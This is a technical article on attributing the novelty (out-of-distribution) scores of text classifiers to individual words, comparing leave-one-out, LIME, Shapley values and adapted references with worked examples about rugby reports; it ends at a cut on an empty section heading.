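# Word-level attribution of novelty scores in text classifiers

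## Novelty scores and what it means to divide one among words

A text classifier sorts documents into categories that its developers fixed in advance, and it has no category for anything else. Novelty detection, also known as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, gives each incoming text a score for how little it resembles the classifier's training data, and flags the text if the score is high. Word-level attribution then divides the score among the words to show which of them made the text look new. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023), Baran, Baran and colleagues describe document-processing systems that pass flagged documents to a human expert. The score alone gives that expert little information about why a document was flagged.

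In *Measuring the Novelty of Natural Language Text*, Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao (2020) trained a classifier on cricket and football reports from the BBC Sport website and then gave it rugby reports. An ordinary neural classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one, so it must divide all the probability between cricket and football, however badly both fit. A detector running beside it can flag a rugby report as new, and the user may then ask which words made it look new. The answer depends on how the detector computes its score and on what the user means by the question, so the obvious guess, "rugby", may be wrong.

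### Four ways to compute the score

The novelty score $N(x)$ of a text $x$ is higher for more novel texts, and the detector flags $x$ when $N(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Developers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution texts, those from the same distribution as the training data, pass without a flag. Out-of-distribution (OOD) texts come from a different source, topic or style. Several authors score familiarity instead and flag low values, so their formulas need a change of sign before they can be compared with $N(x)$. Most detectors for text fall into four families.

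- Classifier confidence: a text is novel if even the most probable category has a low probability. $N(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$, where $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability of category $k$.
- Distance from the training data: a text is novel if its embedding $z$, the vector that represents it inside the network, lies far from those of the training texts. $N(x) = \min_k\, (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$, where $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of the embeddings in category $k$.
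- Language-model likelihood: a text is novel if a model trained to predict in-distribution text gives it a low probability. $N(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, where $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are its tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads.
- Learned rules: a text is novel if it satisfies few of the rules that describe the known categories. $N(x) = m - \sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j(x)$, where $C_j(x)$ is 1 if the text satisfies rule $j$ and 0 if it does not.

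The distance in the second formula is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary widely. It can be computed at any layer of the network, since each layer produces a new embedding. According to *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), the last layer, which most developers use, is rarely the best for detection. Using a different layer changes the score and may change which words it is attributed to. The rules in the last formula come from a Tsetlin machine, a classifier that learns which combinations of present and absent words go with each category.

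Of the four scores, only the likelihood score is already divided, because it is a sum with one term per token. The rule score is also a sum, but it has one term per rule, and a rule usually involves several words. The confidence and distance scores are single numbers computed from the whole text, so dividing them requires choosing a method.

### What an attribution is

An attribution is a number $a_i$ for each word $i$, positive if the word raised the novelty score and negative if it lowered it. Raising and lowering need a point of comparison, the reference $r$. This may be an empty document, the same text with its words masked, or a typical document from the training set. An attribution has the property of completeness if its numbers account for the whole difference between text and reference:

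$$\sum_i a_i = N(x) - N(r).$$

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which deletes a word, scores the text again and records the change: $a_i = N(x) - N(x \text{ without word } i)$.

A small invented detector shows how these definitions work. *Word-level Human Interpretable Scoring Mechanism for Novel Text Detection Using Tsetlin Machines* (Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao, 2021) uses "England won the rugby match despite using old ball" as its example of a novel text. Suppose the detector's classifier starts at even odds between cricket and football, and each word in this sentence multiplies the odds. "Ball" multiplies them by 7 in favour of cricket, since cricket writers count every delivery as a ball, and "match" multiplies them by 3 in favour of football. No other word changes the odds. "Rugby" has no effect because it was not in the training data.

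The odds on cricket are then 7 to 3, so the top probability is 0.70 and the confidence formula gives a novelty score of 0.30. Without "match", the odds are 7 to 1 and the score falls to 0.125, so the leave-one-out attribution of "match" is +0.175. Without "ball", the odds are 3 to 1 for football and the score is 0.25, so "ball" has an attribution of +0.05. Without "rugby", the score stays at 0.30, so "rugby" has an attribution of zero.

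These attributions sum to 0.225. An empty document leaves the odds even and scores 0.50, which is 0.20 more than the text scores, so completeness would require a sum of −0.20. Leave-one-out gets even the sign wrong because the two words are evidence for opposite classes. Each word raises the score when the other is present, by cancelling its evidence, but either word alone would give the classifier a higher top probability than an empty document, and so a lower score. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added, do satisfy completeness, but they take far more computation.

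The zero for "rugby" also shows how a faithful attribution, which reflects what the detector computes, can differ from a plausible one, which agrees with what a person would expect. Highlighting "match" is faithful here, though most readers would take it for a bug, whereas highlighting "rugby" would be plausible but unfaithful. Readers can judge only plausibility by eye, so faithfulness has to be tested separately.

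Leave-one-out is a perturbation-based method, meaning that it removes or replaces a feature and watches the output. In *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection*, Yuan and Wu (2022) divide after-the-fact explanations into these and gradient-based ones, which calculate how fast the output changes with each input feature. The interpretable detectors in the survey's summary table work on images, tables of measurements, time series or event sequences. None is listed as working on text, which suggests that evidence on text was thin at the time.

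### From pieces of words to words

Most current models read subword tokens, so an uncommon word may be split into several pieces, but the user wants one number for the word. For likelihood scores, the surprisals of the pieces add up to the surprisal of the word. This is because a language model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given everything before it, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) write in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of such a probability, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

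Suppose a model splits "flyhalf", a rugby position, into "fly" and "half", and assigns a probability of 1/64 to "fly" and 1/4 to "half" given "fly". With base-2 logarithms, the surprisals are 6 and 2 bits. The whole word has a probability of 1/256 and a surprisal of 8 bits. If the novelty score is the average surprisal per token in a 20-token text, "flyhalf" contributes 8/20, or 0.4 bits. Scoring each word by the mean of its pieces (4 bits here) or by the larger one (6 bits) would mean that the word scores no longer sum to the score of the text.

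The same rule applies to any attribution that is complete at the level of tokens, so a word's attribution is the signed sum of its pieces' attributions. Leave-one-out should instead delete all the pieces of a word together and score the text once. Deleting only "half" would leave "fly", another word with its own associations, and the effects of two separate deletions may not add up to the effect of deleting both pieces together.

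### Contribution, rarity and contrast

"Which words made this text look new?" can mean at least three things. It can be a question about contribution (which words raised this detector's score for this text), rarity (which words are uncommon in the training data), or contrast (which words distinguish a new group of texts from the old ones). A word count is enough to answer the rarity question, without a detector.

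The words in the rugby sentence rank differently for each. Bhattarai and colleagues pair it with a known example, "England won the cricket match by hitting six in the last ball." They train a Tsetlin machine to tell the two apart and divide each word's share of the evidence for rugby by its share of the evidence for cricket, so a value above 1 points towards rugby. The table lists their contrast scores beside each word's count in the cricket sentence and its leave-one-out contribution from the invented confidence detector.

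| Word | Contribution (invented detector) | Occurrences in the known sentence | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| rugby | 0 | 0 | 4.65 |
| old | 0 | 0 | 2.31 |
| match | +0.175 | 1 | 2.17 |
| won | 0 | 1 | 2.17 |
| despite | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| England | 0 | 1 | 1.07 |
| ball | +0.05 | 1 | 1.07 |

"Rugby", "old" and "despite" tie for first place in rarity. "Rugby" clearly ranks first in contrast, while "despite", which the cricket sentence lacks, ranks below "won", which both sentences contain. "Match" ranks first in contribution. Two sentences are a tiny corpus, and another detector would produce different values in the first of the three columns. A language model trained on cricket and football would probably assign "rugby" a low probability after "England won the", which would make its contribution large.

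The questions also differ in what is needed to answer them. Contrast requires a collection of texts already labelled as novel. In their full experiment on BBC Sport, Bhattarai and colleagues trained on both groups, and "rugby" appeared 5 times in the rules for the known class and 215 times in the rules for the novel one. These counts are good evidence about rugby reports in general, but they cannot explain why another detector flagged one particular report on the day it arrived, when nobody had a collection of rugby reports to compare it with.

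Rarity is also easy to confuse with the rest. The baseline in the same paper is TF-IDF, a standard weight that multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a second factor. This factor is larger when fewer documents contain the word. The paper computes it from both groups of documents, so "rugby" loses weight because many rugby reports contain it, and the baseline no longer measures rarity in the training data alone. By contrast, a player's misspelt name would top any list of rare words, but it would give the reader no information about rugby and quite possibly leave the detector's score unchanged.

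### Semantic shift and background shift

Even for a single detector and a single question, the words that an attribution can be expected to highlight depend on how the text differs from the training data. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split the features of a text into semantic features, which help to determine the label, and background features, which are independent of it. Semantic shift is a change in the semantic features. In their example, a dialogue system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is a change in the background features, as when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews. The words of praise are still familiar ("best", "beautifully"), but "book" has replaced "movie".

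The rugby report is close to a pure case of semantic shift, because it comes from the same website and the same two years as the training reports. A few topic words should therefore account for most of its novelty. A cricket fan's tweet about a match would be a background shift. Its novelty would plausibly come from many small contributions spread across the text, such as abbreviations, hashtags and missing capitals, so a highlight on "wicket" should arouse suspicion.

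The families of detectors do not respond equally to the two shifts. Let $\phi_s$ stand for the semantic features and $\phi_b$ for the background features, and assume that the two are independent. The classifier's probability for a label $y$ is then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y),$$

because $p(\phi_b \mid y)$ is the same for every label and cancels. An ideal confidence score therefore ignores the background altogether, whereas a likelihood score takes in both parts.

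Arora and colleagues checked this on pairs of English datasets, using RoBERTa as the classifier and GPT-2 as the language model, both fine-tuned on the in-distribution texts. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random OOD text gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50%. For semantic shift, they trained on the five largest categories of a news collection and tested on the other 36. Confidence reached 78.9% and likelihood 60.2%. For background shift, they trained on sentences from film reviews and tested on Yelp reviews of businesses. Likelihood reached 98.7% and confidence 57.5%. Likelihood did better on all but one of their twelve background-shift pairs, which came from sentiment classification and natural language inference.

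Oddly, the classifier was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews (94.4%) than on its own test data (93.8%), so its high confidence was justified and there was little reason for the confidence detector's score to rise. An attribution method will still return a number for every word here, but those numbers divide a score that barely differs from that of a familiar text. The user would do better to look at the score first.

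Whether a word counts as background depends on the task. The word "movie", for example, is background for a sentiment classifier but semantic for one that sorts reviews by product. Arora and colleagues call the split between background and semantic features a simplification. Style can also be semantic. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Novelty Detection and Accommodation in NLP*, built a test from Amazon reviews in which the label is the author, with 100 known authors and 100 new ones. Punctuation and phrasing help determine the label in this test, so a change of style is a semantic shift.

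A text can also be novel because of how its words are combined, even when each word is familiar. Baran and colleagues made nonsense headlines of this kind by drawing words at random from each news category. Even if a detector caught every such headline, there would be no good way to say which word made it novel. On headlines made from the training categories, the best of their eight detectors reached an AUROC of only 67.6%, and the standard confidence score reached 59.0%.

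### Detectors for text in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work applies the older scores to different embeddings. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025; revised August 2026) compares detectors on embeddings from early models such as BERT and from large language models, including LLaMA-3, Mistral and OpenAI's embedding models. Detection performance depended most on the quality of the embedding. Deep-learning detectors had no advantage over simple ones such as k-nearest neighbours, which measures the distance to the nearest training texts, or the one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. Nearest-neighbour distance had also outperformed seven other methods, including the confidence score, in most of the tests by Baran and colleagues.

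Such pipelines often average a text's token vectors to get one vector for the whole text. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) argue in *AP-OOD* that averaging can hide the anomaly. In their toy example, familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while novel texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0). They instead use attention pooling, a weighted average in which a learned vector determines each token's weight. On a model trained to summarise BBC articles, with the threshold at the usual 95%, their method missed 4.67% of OOD inputs, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. On translation the gain was small (77.08% to 70.37%), and they did not test classifiers.

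Better detection does not necessarily make attribution easier, as their toy example shows. If the learned vector is (1, 1), one of the places where familiar tokens lie, the pooled value of a familiar text is close to 2, because the token near (1, 1) dominates the average. In a novel text both tokens give 0, so the pooled value is 0 and the squared distance from normal is about 4. The text is novel because it has no token near (1, 1), and deleting either of its tokens leaves the value at 0. Leave-one-out therefore assigns nothing to either word, even though the detector rightly flags the text.

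Large language models have changed the likelihood family more. Zhang and colleagues compare a general pretrained model with a copy of it fine-tuned on the in-distribution texts. In logarithms their score is

$$N(x) = \sum_t \left[\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right],$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$. With newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and film-review sentences as the novel ones, this ratio separated the two perfectly with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model (AUROC 1.000), while likelihood alone scored 0.008, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Length is the probable culprit. Likelihood without an average over tokens falls with every extra word, and the film-review sentences are far shorter than the posts. The ratio is still a sum over tokens and divides just as easily. It should also give cleaner word scores, since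 a misspelt name is improbable under both models and most of its surprisal cancels.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) make a similar correction to distance scores. They subtract a text's distance to a broad sample of web text from its distance to the training data. For a summariser trained on BBC news, this raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828.

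*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) detects machine-written text by treating the output of language models as in-distribution and human writing as novel, arguing that human writing is too varied to form one coherent distribution. Word scores from such a detector would mark the words that make a passage look human, so a user has to know what the training data were to interpret the scores.

According to Xiao and Fan, people apply large language models to this task in three ways: they use the model to embed text, fine-tune it into a detector for one domain, or prompt a general model to judge whether a text is anomalous. A prompted model may return a verdict without a score, which leaves nothing to divide among the words. It will still list the suspicious words if asked, and for the rugby report the list would very likely begin with "rugby". That answer is plausible, but without a score to test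 it against, nobody can tell whether it is faithful.

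## Removing words and measuring the change

The most direct way to measure how much a word matters to a detector is to remove it and score the text again. Methods that do this need only the detector's output, so they work for all four families of detector, even when a user can reach the detector only through a web service. The methods differ mainly in which words they remove together and what they replace them with. Either choice can turn a positive attribution into a negative one.

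### Leave-one-out and the problem of redundant words

Leave-one-out scores the full text once, then rescores it with each word removed in turn, so a text of $n$ words takes $n+1$ detector calls. It involves no sampling, so two runs give the same result if the detector is deterministic.

Leave-one-out can miss the influence of redundant words. Suppose a report contains two unfamiliar words, "scrum" and "lineout", and the novelty score is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word leaves the other in place, so the score stays at 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words 0, although they are the only words that influence the score.

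Some real detectors come close to this. In *SIM*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) give every token an anomaly score and use the highest one as the document's score. They chose the maximum because anomalous tokens often make up less than 1% of the tokens in their kind of data, and an average would hide them. In one text message, the garbled string "Kjjjjggjgjytfd" had the top score, 0.61. If the message had contained a second string with a score of 0.60, deleting the first would have lowered the document's score by only 0.01 (ignoring any effect on the other tokens' scores). Averaging avoids this problem because every token contributes its own score divided by the number of tokens. But for detection, according to *DiFA* (2026), which describes another token-level detector, averaging dilutes rare but decisive tokens, while the maximum can overreact to a single noisy one.

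### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes many words at a time and fits a simple model to the results. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists the steps for a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The steps below use a novelty score in place of the classifier's probability.

1. Make $m$ copies of the text, deleting a random subset of the words from each. The guardrail study used 1,500 copies.
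2. Score every copy with the detector.
3. Give each copy a weight $\pi_k$, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from the words present, usually restricted to the most informative words (25 in the guardrail study).

The last step chooses an intercept $b$ and word weights $w_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\pi_k\Big(N(x_k)-b-\sum_i w_i z_{ki}\Big)^2,$$

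where $z_{ki}$ is 1 if copy $x_k$ keeps word $i$ and 0 if it does not. The weight $w_i$ serves as the attribution of word $i$.

In the example with "scrum" and "lineout", suppose each copy keeps each word with a probability of one half, and all copies have equal weight. Copies with "scrum" always score 1, while copies without it score 1 only if they contain "lineout", which half of them do. The average difference is 0.5, and this is the weight each word gets. Now suppose that every deleted word divides a copy's weight by 9. "Lineout" is then present in 90% of copies by weight, so copies without "scrum" have a weighted average score of 0.9, and each word's weight drops to 0.1. The more weight LIME gives to copies close to the original text, the closer its word weights get to the zeros that leave-one-out produces.

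The user therefore has to choose how quickly the weights fall off, and no setting is clearly right. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compared LIME with SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, for detecting shifts in tabular data. The two detected shifts about equally well, but LIME took much longer to run, and its explanations could be unstable because they depend on how the neighbourhood is defined.

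Random deletion also adds sampling error. With equal weights, the standard error of each attribution in the example is about $0.5/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ copies, or 0.013 for 1,500. Unequal weights make it larger because a few copies then dominate the fit. LIME does not guarantee completeness either. With the steeper weighting, the two attributions sum to 0.2, although the full text scores 1 more than a text without either word.

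Choosing a cut-off for which words to highlight is also difficult. The guardrail study tuned its cut-off on prompts whose unsafe words already had labels. A user whose detector has just flagged a new kind of document is unlikely to have such labels.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. To apply them to a text, let $W$ be the set of its $n$ words and $v(S)$ the novelty score when only the words in $S$ are present. The attribution of word $i$ is

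$$a_i=\sum_{S\subseteq W\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$, so the formula averages the word's effect over all orders.

Adding "scrum" before "lineout" raises the score from 0 to 1, while adding it after "lineout" changes nothing. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so "scrum" gets an attribution of 0.5, and so does "lineout". The two attributions sum to 1, the difference in score between the text and an empty document.

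The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), which studies how SHAP and LIME display text in right-to-left languages, notes that this becomes intractable beyond a few tokens. A common shortcut is to sample. In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) drew random orders and averaged the changes over only those. The table compares how much computation is needed and gives standard errors for the two-word example.

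| Method | Detector calls | 20 words | 200 words | Standard error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ | 21 | 201 | 0 |
| LIME, 1,500 equally weighted copies | 1,501 | 1,501 | 1,501 | 0.013 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 | about $1.6\times10^{60}$ | 0 |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | $100(n-1)+2$ | 1,902 | 19,902 | 0.05 |

The error of the sampled values is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. Reducing it from 0.05 with 100 orders to 0.01 takes 2,500 orders, or 47,502 calls for a text of 20 words. With 100 orders, a difference of 0.02 between two words is too small to rank one above the other.

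Kernel SHAP reduces the computation by fitting a linear model to sampled copies, as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) used the default sample size of $2n + 2{,}048$, or 2,448 copies for 200 words. The result is still an estimate and can change between runs.

### What replaces a removed word

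Both LIME and Shapley values require scores for texts with many words missing. This is a bigger problem for a novelty detector than for most models, because it is designed to detect text unlike its training data, and a report with half its words deleted fits that description. Part of the change in score may therefore come from the gaps in the text, regardless of what the deleted words meant.

The empty text may even score higher than the document, as it did with the invented cricket-and-football detector. Suppose a document scores 0.7, above the threshold, and the empty text scores 0.9. The attributions must then sum to −0.2, so the document's words appear on balance to have made it look familiar, even though the detector flagged it as new. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the change from an empty text, and the user presumably wanted the change from an ordinary one.

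Replacing a word with a mask token, instead of deleting it, keeps the length of the text and the positions of the other words. Many language models are trained on masked text, but seldom with half of the words masked at once. *ADALog* (2025) detects anomalies in computer logs by masking tokens and checking how well a language model predicts them. When it masked 25% or 50% of the tokens, accuracy dropped more steeply at strict thresholds, which suggests that the anomaly scores had become more variable. *ADALog* used masks for detection, not attribution, but the copies of a text made for LIME or Shapley values can have just as large a share of their words masked.

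*What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) scales each token's embedding by a learned amount instead of either keeping or removing the token entirely. The experiments used a classifier for DNA sequences, and the method requires access to the embeddings as well as the output.

Another option is to sample a replacement that fits the words left in place and to average over many samples:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[N(x')\mid x'_S=x_S\big],$$

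where $x'$ is a random text that agrees with $x$ on the words in $S$. The filled-in texts should look natural, but Takeishi and Kawahara point out a problem with anomalies. The model has to predict the missing features from the remaining ones, which may themselves be out-of-distribution, so its predictions are unreliable. For the rugby report, a general language model that sees "scrum" nearby might well fill the gap left by "rugby" with "rugby" again, and the word would get an attribution of zero. A model trained only on cricket and football reports would avoid that particular mistake, but it would have no experience of what belongs near "scrum".

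The remaining common choice is to take replacement values from typical training examples. This is easy in a table, where every example has a value in the same column, but harder in text, where the fifth word of one report has no counterpart in another. Methods for text therefore usually replace embeddings instead of words. The choice of examples also affects the result. In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025), Noorchenarboo and Grolinger used training examples that resembled each anomaly rather than random ones. This reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average across ten models and five datasets of energy readings. Because a method can make the same mistake every time, more consistent explanations are not necessarily more faithful.

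The choice of replacement can determine whether a word gets any attribution. In the toy example by Hofmann and colleagues, a text is novel because it lacks a token near (1, 1), and deleting either of its two tokens leaves the score unchanged. Replacing either token with a familiar one near (1, 1) removes almost all of the novelty, so each gets an attribution close to the full score of about 4. Replacing it with the other kind of familiar token, near (−1, −1), does not lower the score.

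### A reference adapted to the text

Takeishi and Kawahara's remedy is to choose the replacement afresh for each input and each set of features kept. They fix the features in $S$, change the others to make the score as low as possible, and use that score as the value of $S$:

$$v(S)=\min_{y\in M_x,\;y_S=x_S}N(y),$$

where $M_x$ is a neighbourhood of the input $x$. The value of $S$ is then the novelty that remains after everything outside $S$ has become as familiar as possible.

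This definition rules out the total of −0.2. Keeping one more feature fixed leaves fewer ways to lower the score, so $v(S)$ never falls as $S$ grows. Every attribution is therefore zero or positive, and the attributions sum to the document's score minus the lowest score in its neighbourhood.

For example, the invented cricket-and-football detector scores the rugby sentence at 0.30. In this detector, "ball" is evidence for cricket, "match" is evidence for football, and all other words are neutral. Suppose each word outside $S$ may either stay or be replaced by a neutral word.

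| Words kept | Score with the rest deleted | Lowest score with the rest free to change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| match | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ball | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| match and ball | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With deletion, the Shapley value of "match" is −0.0375, the average of its contributions when added first (−0.25) and second (+0.175). The value of "ball" is −0.1625. With the adapted reference, "match" gets +0.15 and "ball" gets +0.025. These sum to 0.175, the amount by which the sentence's score exceeds that of its most familiar variant, which contains "ball" without "match".

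Finding the minimum for every subset would take too long, so Takeishi and Kawahara simplify twice. They first replace the fixed neighbourhood with a penalty for moving away from the input, and look for a local minimum of

$$N(y)+\gamma\,\overline{r^2},\qquad r_i=\frac{y_i-x_i}{x_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the relative change in feature $i$, the bar stands for the mean over $S^c$ (the features outside $S$), and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the penalty. They then solve this problem only for the empty set and for each single feature. Writing $\hat{x}(\cdot)$ for these solutions, they fill in the features outside any larger set with the average

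$$\tilde{x}_{S^c}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|+1}\Big(\hat{x}(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\hat{x}(\{i\})\Big).$$

An input with $d$ features needs $d+1$ minimisations. The approximations weaken the guarantee, and some attributions were negative. In the experiments, treating only positive attributions as signs of an anomaly worked better.

These experiments used six datasets of tables rather than text, covering medical measurements, network connections and properties of molecules, with 6 to 274 features. To create an anomaly with a known cause, Takeishi and Kawahara changed one feature of a normal example, typically by one to two standard deviations, and checked how highly each method ranked that feature. They repeated this 100 times for each setting. Their measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. The table gives the results for a Gaussian mixture,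 a detector that scores an input by how improbable it is under a weighted sum of bell curves.

| Dataset (features) | Each feature scored alone | Local linear model | Kernel SHAP, fixed references | Kernel SHAP, nearest training examples | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (6) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer (9) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Network attacks (10) | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
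| Lymphography (59) | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Musk molecules (166) | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Arrhythmia (274) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Across the four detectors and six datasets, the adapted reference beat kernel SHAP with fixed references in 22 of 24 settings. This is good evidence that the choice of reference matters, at least for tabular data. The network attack data is an exception, since scoring each feature alone worked much better there. The type of detector mattered too. On the arrhythmia data, the adapted reference's score fell from 0.58 with the Gaussian mixture to 0.04 with DAGMM, a neural detector for which no method exceeded 0.19.

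Takeishi and Kawahara also tested real anomalies, using a statistical test to estimate which features differed most from normal. The results were less consistent. With the Gaussian mixture, the adapted reference scored 0.97 on the thyroid data and kernel SHAP scored 0.79, but both scored 0.28 on the breast cancer data.

The method would need some changes to work on text. The minimisation follows the gradient of the score, so it needs more than access to the model's outputs, and it makes small changes to numbers, which is impossible with words. A developer could search over substitute words or work on embeddings. Takeishi and Kawahara report quick results for 100 to 500 features and leave larger inputs as an open problem, but the embeddings of a 200-word text, at 768 numbers per word, have 153,600. The lowest-scoring substitute could also be nonsense, in which case the comparison would again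 be with an unnatural text.

### From words to sentences

The removed units can also be phrases or whole sentences. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025), for example, applied LIME to credit-scoring models by randomly removing words or phrases. Larger units require fewer detector calls, and removing a whole sentence usually leaves the remaining text grammatical.

In an appendix to their work on summarisation and translation, Ren and colleagues applied leave-one-out to sentences. They scored an article with and without each sentence and took the drop in the novelty score as that sentence's attribution. In their example, a news article scraped from the web with tweets and emojis mixed into the text, the tweets got positive attributions and the main text got negative ones. This demonstrates the method directly on text, and the highlighted passages are plausible,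 but the evidence is a single article chosen as an illustration. The appendix gives no measurement of how often the method finds such passages.

Ren and colleagues average token vectors before measuring distance, and averaging alone can produce negative attributions. For example, an article might have ten equally long sentences, with an embedding of 0 for eight ordinary ones and 5 for two tweets. The centre of the training data is 0. The average embedding is 1, so the score, which is the squared distance from the centre, is also 1. Removing one tweet lowers the average to 5/9 and the score to 0.31, so each tweet gets +0.69. Removing an ordinary sentence raises the average to 10/9 and the score to 1.23, so each ordinary sentence gets −0.23. The ordinary sentences get negative attributions because they dilute the tweets, not because they are unusually familiar. The ten attributions sum to about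 −0.49, even though the article is further from the centre than a normal one.

Removing whole sentences can also serve as a first pass. For an article with 40 sentences of 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 801 classifier calls. Scoring the sentences first, and then only the words in the highest-ranked sentence, takes 61. This method can miss novelty that comes from a combination of words in different sentences.

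### Interactions between words

Attributions to single words cannot show whether words matter separately or together. Suppose one text contains "scrum" and "lineout", either of which is enough to raise the score to 1. Another text is novel only because it contains both "bowler", familiar from cricket, and "penalty", familiar from football, and its score is 1 only if both are present. Shapley values give 0.5 to each word in both texts. Leave-one-out gives 0 to each word in the first text and 1 to each word in the second, where the attributions add up to 2 although the score is 1.

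An interaction score tells the two cases apart. For words $i$ and $j$, it is

$$I_{ij}=N(x)-N(x\setminus i)-N(x\setminus j)+N(x\setminus\{i,j\}),$$

where $x\setminus i$ is the text without word $i$. A positive value means that the words add more novelty together than they do separately, and a negative value means that they duplicate each other. "Bowler" and "penalty" get $1-0-0+0=+1$. "Scrum" and "lineout" get $1-1-1+0=-1$.

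In the rugby sentence, "match" and "ball" have an interaction of $0.30-0.125-0.25+0.50=+0.425$. This is larger in magnitude than either word's attribution under leave-one-out or Shapley values. It also indicates that the two words conflict, which would be hard to guess if only "match" were highlighted.

The simple formula misses redundancy among three words. If the first text also contained "flyhalf", and any one of the three words were enough for a score of 1, deleting two of them would not change the score, so every pair would have an interaction of 0. The Shapley interaction index averages the same calculation over different subsets of the remaining words. It gives each pair −0.5 here, but requires much more computation.

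Even the simple version needs many calls. A text of 20 words has 190 pairs and needs 211 calls, while a text of 200 words has 19,900 pairs and needs 20,101. Checking only the pairs of words with large leave-one-out attributions would save calls, but it would discard "scrum" and "lineout", which both have attributions of zero. Limiting the search to neighbouring words or to words in the same sentence is safer if the user expects odd phrases. The clauses of a Tsetlin machine list combinations of words explicitly, so finding combinations takes less computation with that kind of detector.

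Interaction scores work best when a few word pairs account for the novelty. In Baran and colleagues' nonsense headlines, almost any pair may be slightly odd, so no short list of pairs would explain the score.

### Scoring each token directly

Some recent methods for text score each token's novelty directly instead of removing words. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built TokenCore, which stores the embeddings of tokens from normal documents and scores a new token by its distance to the nearest stored one. SIM splits each token's embedding into parts and trains a small network to find unusual relations between those parts. These methods score every token in one pass over the text and don't require choosing a replacement for a removed word.

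Yan and colleagues tested this approach on three datasets with labels for the anomalous tokens, which were grammatical errors, negative words in reviews and garbled strings in text messages. SIM's token-level AUROC averaged 81.79%, compared with 72.05% for TokenCore. Because anomalous tokens are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged tokens that are anomalous, was 3.35% for TokenCore and 17.26% for SIM, so most tokens highlighted by even the better method would be false alarms.

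A direct score can also assign novelty to the wrong token. The embeddings come from BERT, which computes each token's vector from the whole text, so an odd word can change the vectors of its neighbours. Takeishi studied the same problem in a table of car specifications. His detector reconstructed each car's 11 features from a compressed version and summed the errors to get a novelty score. In one trial, he gave a car an abnormal weight, but the largest error was in its engine size. Across 957 trials in which he set one feature to its maximum, the altered feature had the largest error in 31.6% and the largest Shapley value in 48.4%.

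Shapley values were therefore worth the extra computation in that table, even though the score was already a sum with one term per feature. Yan and colleagues compared SIM with eight other detectors, but not with leave-one-out, LIME or Shapley values, so their results don't show whether the same is true for text.

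## Classifier confidence and embedding distance

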